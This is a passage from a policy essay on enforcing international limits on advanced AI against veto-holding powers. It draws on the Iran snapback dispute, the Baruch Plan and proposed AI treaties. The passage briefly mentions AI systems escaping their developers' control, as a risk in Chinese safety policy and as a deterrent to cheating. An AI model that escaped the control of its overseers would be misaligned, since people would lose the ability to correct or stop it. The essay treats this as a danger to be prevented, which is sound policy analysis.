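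New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, declined in stages. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped on-site inspections in August 2022 and that the State Department formally reported it as non-compliant in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States responded in June by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, although compliance had become harder to check. The treaty expired in February 2026. Each side had matched the other's withdrawal from inspections, and two equal powers enforcing a treaty themselves could not easily do more.

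### How snapback reversed the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried something new inside the Security Council. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection, and in return the other parties (the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union) agreed to lift sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Under the usual rule the Council would have had to vote for them again, and Russia or China could have vetoed them. Council resolution 2231 therefore reversed the question:

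1. Any government taking part in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions would return automatically when the 30 days were over.

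The United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that kept them lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this, because defeating the resolution would only help bring the sanctions back. The World Trade Organization already had a similar rule, which authorized retaliation unless members agreed by consensus to reject it.

Russia and China accepted this when the Council adopted the resolution by 15 votes to none (United Nations, 2015). It was a limited concession, since they had already voted for the sanctions between 2006 and 2010 and were only agreeing not to obstruct their return. Unless someone used the mechanism first, it would lapse with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025. Companies also had some protection, because restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed.

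President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In August 2020 the United States became the first government to try snapback, notifying the Council that it was starting the process. Its legal case, which the United Nations (2020) circulated, was that resolution 2231 listed the United States by name as a participant, and that leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not alter a right that came from the resolution. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected this argument. The Secretary-General took no steps to restore the sanctions, and the next American administration dropped the claim.

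### August and September 2025

France, Germany and Britain had remained in the deal, so their standing was much stronger. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The three European governments sent their notification on 28 August, according to Iran Watch's *Iran-China-Russia Joint Letter to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), just early enough for the 30 days to end before the October deadline.

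The Europeans offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. Russia and China considered this real progress, while the Europeans thought it fell short of their conditions.

The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even if no Western member had held a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of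 Action*, that proposal failed by the same margin.

Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts give the date as 28 September. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force and restored the sanctions list and the oversight committee's web pages. The voting rule worked as its designers intended, and two permanent members that opposed the sanctions could not stop them.

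### "There has been no snapback"

Russia and China did not accept the result. On 26 September the Russian delegate told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations. Security Council Report (2025), the publication of a research group that follows the Council, records that Iran, Russia and China had already called the notification "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it abandoned the deal, had kept national sanctions they were supposed to lift, and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure.

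Some of this has merit. The Europeans did keep some sanctions in October 2023 that the deal required them to end, and lawyers recognise a general principle that a government which disowns an agreement cannot claim rights under it. But unlike the United States before its attempt in 2020, the Europeans had not left the deal, and they said they had withheld the relief because Iran was already far over the limits. The text of Resolution 2231 also supported the British delegate, since it required only that a participant notify the Council of what it believed to be serious non-performance. The drafters had kept the trigger simple so that no one could block it, and they had not appointed anyone to decide whether a notification was valid.

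In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the UN envoys of China, Iran and Russia restated their position and declared that all the provisions of resolution 2231 had ended, along with the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025). The Western governments hold that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired. Council members therefore disagree about whether binding sanctions exist, though a majority of them and the Secretariat believe they do.

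Refusing to recognise the sanctions had practical effects because UN sanctions need people to run them. A committee of all fifteen Council members supervises them by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. Independent experts investigate evasion and report to the committee. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the dispute over the Iran committee kept the Council from agreeing on that year's chairs for any of its committees. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, acted as chair of the Iran committee and drafted the committee's report.

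In June the Russian delegate objected even to holding a meeting on the subject. The veto did not apply because whether to meet is a procedural question, and the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to go ahead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Liberia's delegate suggested that the Secretary-General arrange temporary reporting until the members could agree. The members spent much of the meeting repeating their legal positions.

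The panel of experts meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran never started work. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council could not agree on the panel's members, who must be approved by consensus. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend it for a year. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The Russian delegate told the Council that the subject was no longer on its agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

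The veto ended the panel but left the sanctions in place. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (1 October 2026) reports that the British ambassador told the General Assembly they were still binding on every UN member. Governments that accept this are supposed to freeze Iranian assets and refuse to trade arms with Iran, but Russia does not accept it. An editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, presents Washington's allegation that Russia breached the restored sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

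Iran has not returned to compliance either. On 9 September 2026, while Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel, the IAEA's board voted to report it to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Iran says it cannot safely admit inspectors to bombed sites, but would accept verification as part of a wider settlement. The agency cannot confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. The effect of the restored sanctions is hard to judge, because they came three months after the first bombing and Iran was already under severe American sanctions that did not depend on the United Nations.

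### The veto over monitors and over a court's judgment

Russia had ended the monitoring of North Korea in the same way. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had reported on the UN sanctions there since 2009. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel had been examining Russia's own conduct. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the panel's last report documented violations Russia committed in cooperation with North Korea. Russia argued that the sanctions no longer served their purpose and that the Council should review them regularly.

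The North Korean sanctions survived because the Council had given them no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The monitoring panel's mandate had to be renewed about once a year, so one veto was enough to end it. A future agreement could make the monitoring permanent as well, but Russia and China might be less willing to support a body that neither could later close down.

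Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team in October 2024 to continue reporting on North Korea. The Associated Press mentions a similar team as one possibility for Iran. Such a team doesn't need the Council's permission, but countries friendly to the target can more easily dismiss its findings as partisan, and it cannot claim the access to governments that a UN panel had.

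The United States has used the veto more directly to protect itself. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training rebels against Nicaragua's government and by mining the country's harbours. The United States had withdrawn from the case, saying the Court had no jurisdiction. Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment. The United States vetoed draft resolutions to do so on 31 July and 28 October. Both times, 11 members voted in favour and Britain, France and Thailand abstained.

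An independent court had found that a permanent member committed this violation, and the resolutions contained no sanctions. In November the General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but this had no more effect than its later demands on Russia under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The United States never paid compensation, and a new Nicaraguan government friendly to Washington dropped the claim in 1991.

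### Snapback against a permanent member

Iran had no veto, but on paper the same device could work against a state that has one. The Council could adopt sanctions on a permanent member in advance, suspend them while that state kept an agreement, and let another party restore them by notifying the Council. The violator could not block their return, because the Council would vote only on keeping the sanctions suspended, and a different permanent member could veto that. Legally, this would be stronger than the promise not to vote that the Americans proposed in 1946, which a violator could break by voting "no".

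Conditional sanctions could apply to a permanent member only if it first let the Council adopt them, and none has ever done so. In 2015 Russia and China gave up some of their power to protect Iran, a much smaller concession than accepting such sanctions on themselves.

A permanent member would also have more to fear from snapback than from Baruch's rule, because a single European government could have brought back the sanctions on Iran, whereas punishment under Baruch's rule would still have needed a majority of the Council. Requiring several governments to give notice together would reduce the danger of a malicious or mistaken claim. It would do less to reassure a government like Stalin's, which expected most of the others to side with its chief rival.

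Sanctions on a permanent member would also be harder to enforce. Iran had to rely on Russia and China to obstruct the sanctions committee, but a permanent member would sit on the committee and could block its decisions. Other governments could still enforce the sanctions through their own banks and customs officers, but they can already do much of that without the United Nations. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without a Council vote, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine.

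## How far does the enforcement problem of 1946 resemble that of advanced AI?

The United States and China are the states best able to break an agreement to limit advanced AI. American companies have the most capable systems, and Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both states are permanent members of the Security Council, so if they made such an agreement, each could veto its own punishment for breaking it. This part of Baruch's problem comes from the UN Charter, so it applies to computer chips as it did to plutonium. The technology and the balance of power differ greatly from those of 1946, which makes some penalties easier to impose but may leave much less time to impose them.

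### What the two governments have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has yet accepted a limit on AI that it could break. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit in Washington also ended without a formal AI agreement.

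The two governments did announce two smaller steps. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The quoted passages contain nothing about inspection, violations or penalties. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still used "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that no one had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

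A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), links the channel to a near miss CNN had reported a week earlier. That spring an AI system used by American intelligence analysts had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them. Neither government has confirmed the connection. If it is right, the channel is a tool for preventing accidents that both governments want to avoid, and it would do little about a government that broke a promise on purpose. Huxiu also reports that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China does not want one side to define this alone, much as Gromyko did not want a hostile majority to decide what counted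 as a wilful violation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account had one line on the subject (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not start major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke called this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, and it would be very hard to check from outside whether a human had made a particular decision. No official of either government mentioned enforcement in these accounts.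 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who wants the United Nations involved?

The Security Council held a high-level debate on AI on 24 September 2025. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the United Nations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Yet the day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system.

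American officials have applied this position even to bodies with no power. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel to write reports on AI, with the United States voting against. In Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or hold back AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

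China gives up little by supporting the United Nations. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and published an action plan on standards, infrastructure and help for poorer countries that contained no penalties. If the Security Council took up enforcement, China would have a veto. Molotov wanted atomic control kept inside the Council because the Soviet Union had a veto there too. The American position has changed more since 1946, when Washington proposed an international body that would have owned plutonium plants.

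### Two rivals instead of a monopoly

Baruch could offer to give up the American veto over punishment because the United States expected to win almost any vote in the Council. It can't expect that now. In June and September 2025, it vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported. China usually votes with Russia, but it can't rely on the seven votes against or abstentions it would need to defeat a resolution without a veto. Both the United States and China would lose real protection under a waiver, so it seems unlikely that either would propose one.

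The United States and China are also much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons. Huxiu cites scores from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, based on a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means users would prefer the American answer about 55 per cent of the time. This gap probably understates the American lead. Users' preferences are a poor guide to whether a system can carry out months of research, and the scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies are debating.

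A small gap between rivals makes retaliation more credible. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb production to resume if the Americans cheated. Today, if either government discovered that the other was breaking a limit on AI, it could restart its own work within weeks and without anyone's vote. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. A government that feared a close race might tolerate a good deal of cheating before it ended the agreement.

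A freeze would also favour whoever was ahead when it began. According to Thorbecke, Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The Soviet government had the same complaint about the American timetable for disarmament.

### Uranium, chips and copies

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants could propose outlawing all national uranium mines because uranium had few other uses. AI chips run search engines, medical research and customer service, so no government is likely to make owning them an offence. A treaty could instead make it an offence to run a large data centre without declaring it. That would expose secret data centres, but not what declared ones were doing.

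In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), an early study of the Baruch Plan's possible lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that governments can verify nuclear developments from outside more easily than AI, and can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. Large AI data centres have since become more conspicuous. Some use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them under construction. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the machines, but they would still have to work out what was running on them. A similar problem led the consultants to give up on ordinary inspection.

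The biggest physical difference is that a finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Destroying a plutonium plant would have stopped a bomb programme, but destroying a data centre would leave intact any copies of a model held elsewhere. If a developer published a forbidden model, anyone could keep a copy, and no penalty could undo the release. Toby Ord, whose 2022 study Hatz summarises, cited the Soviet spies in the wartime bomb project to argue that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

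Copying a model offers only a limited escape from punishment, because a violator still needs many chips to run it on a scale that matters, for instance to do the work of thousands of researchers at once. This makes chips the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. A small group with a stolen copy could do harm, but it would be much less likely to gain a lasting military advantage over a great power.

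### Suppliers without a veto

Most of the companies essential to the chip supply are in places without a Security Council veto. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory used with them, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. The governments of these places can block sales to a violator without asking the Security Council. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan joined American restrictions on exports to China.

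The situation was similar in 1946, when the richest known uranium mine was in the Belgian Congo and Belgium had no veto either. In 1944 the United States and Britain had set up a joint trust to buy up the ore. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium, but it needed only four. Soviet troops had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and the Soviet government then opened or took over mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than ore, but China is trying to replace them. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best American chip they may buy under licence, while they built up a domestic chip industry that he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne).

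A chip embargo would have weaknesses as a punishment for breaking a future agreement, first because the United States and its allies have already imposed much of it. Washington tightened it again in November 2026 and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. China has little more to lose by cheating unless an agreement first relaxes these controls, and Huxiu reports that the American trade representative kept them off the agenda for the September talks. An embargo also works slowly, because the violator keeps the chips it already has. Cutting off access to rented computing power abroad would work at once, but a government planning a violation would probably rely on machines at home.

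The third weakness is that the threat works in only one direction. American companies also depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the country that supplies most of its weapons. China can instead apply pressure through rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. It restricted exports of them when the United States raised tariffs in 2025, and a year later Washington was still trying to bring shipments back to an acceptable level (Huizhong Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). Each government can thus already impose a serious economic penalty on the other without a vote, an option Baruch did not have.

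### Companies as violators

In 1946 the American government owned the atomic plants, even where private contractors ran them, and any large violation would have been the act of a government. Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, which weakens Acheson's objection that governments can punish opium traffickers but would not police themselves. A government that wanted to keep an AI agreement could fine a company, shut down its data centre or prosecute its managers. Gromyko's suggestion that each state punish violations on its own territory makes more sense for companies than it did for governments.

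It still fails if the government has ordered the violation or chosen to ignore it. The involvement of companies would then make enforcement harder, because the government could say that a firm had acted without its knowledge and promise an investigation. The other side might lose months deciding whether it faced a crime or a treaty violation.

It is uncertain how firmly each government would police its own companies. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them. Since then, Tencent has issued an 81-page report on its latest model that includes outside tests for severe risks, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed. Chinese officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. The companies took these steps without a treaty, so they could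 also reverse them.

### A danger to the violator

A government that seized a plutonium plant in 1946 would have had little to fear from its own bomb. Advanced AI might be different, since a system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it. A government that believes this has less reason to cheat, so a milder penalty would be enough to deter it.

There is some evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously. A government safety framework published in September 2026 added loss of control to its list of risks, although officials have dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering. Thorbecke argues that the Communist Party has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its grip on power, and that appealing to each side's self-interest may achieve more than an accord between leaders. This is plausible for precautions that a government would want anyway,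 but less convincing for a project that it thinks it can control and expects to bring a decisive advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe noted that the accident risks of AI are more subtle and dependent on theory than those of nuclear weapons, so a government could persuade itself that its own project is safe.

### How much warning would there be?

Both the consultants and Baruch counted warning time from an act that everyone could see. An AI violation might not begin with a visible act, because the chips would already be in the violator's territory and the operators could switch them from serving customers to training a forbidden model without any change outside the building. Building a new data centre takes a year or more and would give about as much warning as the consultants expected. But a training run on existing machines takes a few months, and other governments might learn of it only after it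 was over.

It would also be harder than in 1946 to say when the warning time ran out. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state is sure it could strike back. They saw no obvious level at which further AI progress would stop being useful. Governments would have to decide on punishment without knowing how near the violator was to a decisive capability, or whether one existed.

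AI systems that speed up AI research could shorten the time further. Suppose a violator has 12 months of work left at today's pace, and its own AI doubles that pace every four months. It would finish in about six and a half months, with a little over four of them spent on the first half of the work. A government that discovered the project at the halfway point might think it had six months to respond when it had less than two and a half. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could prevent such an acceleration, so the danger is uncertain. But Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation.

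Baruch's argument for fixing penalties in advance, so that enforcement would be fast, is therefore stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy. But his remedy of removing the veto is no stronger, because the Security Council would still have to meet, judge disputed technical evidence and find governments willing to act, possibly within weeks.

### What researchers take from the comparison

Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that the failure of international control was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They point to conflicting American and Soviet interests around the world and to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, and write that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. On this view, a better punishment clause would not have saved the plan, which agrees with the evidence from the Soviet side. They also caution that 1946 is a single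 case in which one large shock could have changed the result, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on how the talks ended.

Some of their contrasts between the two periods have become less convincing. In 2021 they thought that great-power relations were less zero-sum than in 1946, and that AI was much more open than atomic technology had been. American officials now describe a lead in AI as a defence against China, and the leading companies withhold their strongest models for a time.

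Several writers whom Hatz cites reject nuclear models for governing AI. Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect. These are strong objections to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency or Baruch's Authority, which depended on a material that was scarce and easy to recognise. They are much weaker objections to the comparison over punishment, because a permanent member can veto a resolution on AI as easily as one on nuclear weapons.

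Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can show that a measure which worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI, and it can make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they expect a rival to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing might reach a similar bargain on AI, exempting themselves and imposing strict rules on everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt even this is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a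 stable balance in AI would look like.

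## What would current AI proposals do if the United States or China broke the rules?

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the training of AI models, and monitors report a forbidden training run at a Chinese government data centre. The United States demands a halt, and China denies the report or continues the run. The roles could equally be reversed. Since 2021, researchers and campaigners have published many schemes for controlling advanced AI, and the main approaches would handle this case very differently.

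| Approach | Who decides | Vote needed | What could follow | Can the accused block it? | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency reporting to the Security Council | The agency's board, then the Council | A majority of the board; nine of fifteen in the Council and no veto | UN sanctions or force | The punishment, but not the finding | For nuclear material |
| Treaty council acting by consensus | The United States and China | Both | More monitoring, loss of chips, a call for sanctions | Yes | Not for AI |
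| "Protective action" under the same treaty | Any member | None | Sabotage or military strikes | No | Only against weaker states |
| Treaty council acting by majority | Fifteen governments | A majority | As for the consensus council | No | Not for AI |
| Weighted voting | Members, according to their shares | A set share of the votes | Whatever the treaty allows | Only with a large share or enough allies | For satellites |
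| Threatened sabotage | A rival government | None | Cyberattacks, then strikes | No | Only against weaker states |
| Denial of chips | Supplier governments | None | No new chips or equipment | No, but the United States is a supplier | As export controls |
| Limits built into chips | Whoever holds the keys | Consent to loosen a limit or renew a licence | Chips refuse the work or stop | Only by breaking the lock | In parts |

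### An agency that reports to the Security Council

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, has argued since 2021 for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in 2023 for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. Chesterman wanted a bargain like the IAEA's, in which governments accept limits on dangerous uses in return for help with beneficial ones.

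If the agency followed the IAEA's procedure, its board would refer the Chinese run to the Security Council, where China could veto any penalty. The agency could also withdraw its help from a violator, as the IAEA can, but this would have little effect on China or the United States, which would supply most of that help.

This approach gives a great power the least reason to refuse to join, because it keeps the veto. For the same reason, it does little to increase the penalty a violator would expect. The board's finding could still persuade some governments to impose their own sanctions, since a UN agency's report is harder to dismiss than an accusation from the United States. The finding might matter most in countries that now have no part in governing AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites a UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, that examined some of the most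 prominent international efforts to govern AI. Seven wealthy countries took part in all of them, and more than a hundred countries took part in none.

In the three histories of technology he reviews, Chesterman finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. He writes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. He also thinks the most important divide may be between governments and companies. An agency would be more useful in that kind of conflict, because its report could help a government that wanted to stop one of its own companies.

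*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give specialists the power to stop a project. Projects above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause. In its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group behind the proposal, includes loss of control among the risks that could justify a pause.

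In the Chinese case, the network would order Beijing to stop. But AI safety institutes are mostly government bodies, and a government that had ordered the run could tell its institute to disagree. The other institutes could outvote it, if the rules allowed, but they could not make Beijing obey. The network that the United States and its partners launched in 2024 shares testing methods and has no power over any developer, and China is not a member.

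### A treaty council with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its staff have drafted one of the most detailed treaties to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their capacity would need about four years to reach the 10^24 limit.

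No run above the monitoring level could start without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This partly solves the problem that an AI violation may begin without a visible act, though a run in a secret data centre could still begin without one. To start a forbidden run in a declared data centre, Beijing would have to ignore or expel the American inspector, which would be as clear a signal as seizing one of the Authority's plants would have been under Baruch's 1946 plan.

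An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The dispute would go through these steps:

1. The United States would notify China of its concern. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation did not satisfy Washington, it could ask for a surprise inspection. The council would have to approve this by consensus, so China could refuse. If China agreed, it would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it could also reject individual inspectors.
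3. The council could find a violation and then require more monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action by the members. China could block each of these decisions.

A technical body would run the monitoring and could order a pause in a training run, but each council member could veto its decisions too. No clause takes away the vote of a member accused of breaking the rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the unanimity rule and suggests that the council could serve as a neutral arbitrator. But the council would have only two members, the United States and China, and both would be parties to any dispute between them.

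The veto in this council would cover more than the one Molotov defended in December 1946, which he had agreed should not apply to inspections. Scher and colleagues chose it because they wanted the council to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", and they expected powerful states to join only if the agreement served their security and economic interests. The great powers gave themselves a veto in 1945 for much the same reason.

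MIRI has also considered majority rule. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its clauses with the November agreement but has a different council. Five of its fifteen seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected members. A majority could order an inspection or find a violation, so neither the United States nor China could block either decision alone, which is close to what Baruch wanted. This draft appears to be older than the November agreement. If so, MIRI moved from majority rule to a veto when it recast the treaty as an agreement between the United States and China.

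Even under majority rule, the accused country could reject inspectors. This could become a veto over inspections unless the parties had agreed on a list of inspectors beforehand.

### Any member may attack

The strongest penalty in both MIRI drafts does not depend on the council. A member with "credible evidence" that any state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty could take "protective actions" against it without a vote. It should normally try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first. It could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Aaron Scher had already discussed destroying infrastructure as a possible penalty in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

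The duty to try milder measures first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a forbidden training run would usually be time-sensitive. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at half capacity, would pass the forbidden level in a little over two days, before China's deadline to explain itself. The limit is deliberately low, so this run would probably not be dangerous in itself. A run a hundred times larger would take about three weeks on 100,000 chips. Six days of explanations and travel would leave some time to stop it, but only if monitors had noticed it at once.

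China could thus veto a council decision against it, but its veto would not prevent the United States from bombing it. The council would review the attack afterwards and could condemn it only if the United States agreed. The attack should end once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had stopped, but the United States could also veto that certification.

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, the UN Charter's self-defence clause, and their treaty would stretch it much as the American memorandum of July 1946 did. The treaty would count any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This definition is too broad, as was Baruch's list of offences. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount of computing, so a government that trained a similar model without permission would in principle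 expose itself to attack.

The members would also promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression or retaliate against it. This promise goes further than the one Baruch wanted, because China would be agreeing not to respond if another nuclear power bombed its territory. It seems unlikely that any American or Chinese government would keep that promise, or that a rival would rely on it when deciding whether to attack.

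Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a government from acting in what it sees as self-defence, so it is better to spell out when force is acceptable and what limits apply. Doing so should also make the threat more effective. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to take limited military action. They also think both sides would lose a race to superintelligence, so neither would gain by cheating.

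The last reply is the strongest, since a government that fears its own project has little reason to cheat. But the threat of bombing then matters only for leaders who don't have this fear or who lose it after signing. Those leaders would expect to gain a lot by cheating, and other governments would have to risk nuclear war to stop them. Acheson's objection that no one would carry out the punishment applies fully to this case.

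Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto, so these cases do not show what would happen if the United States or China broke the rules. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

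They accept that keeping the world's AI chips might let a violator build superintelligence too quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against this so that people can keep using current AI, and are optimistic that good monitoring and political will could stop "rogue states". They do not explain why the same measures would stop a great power.

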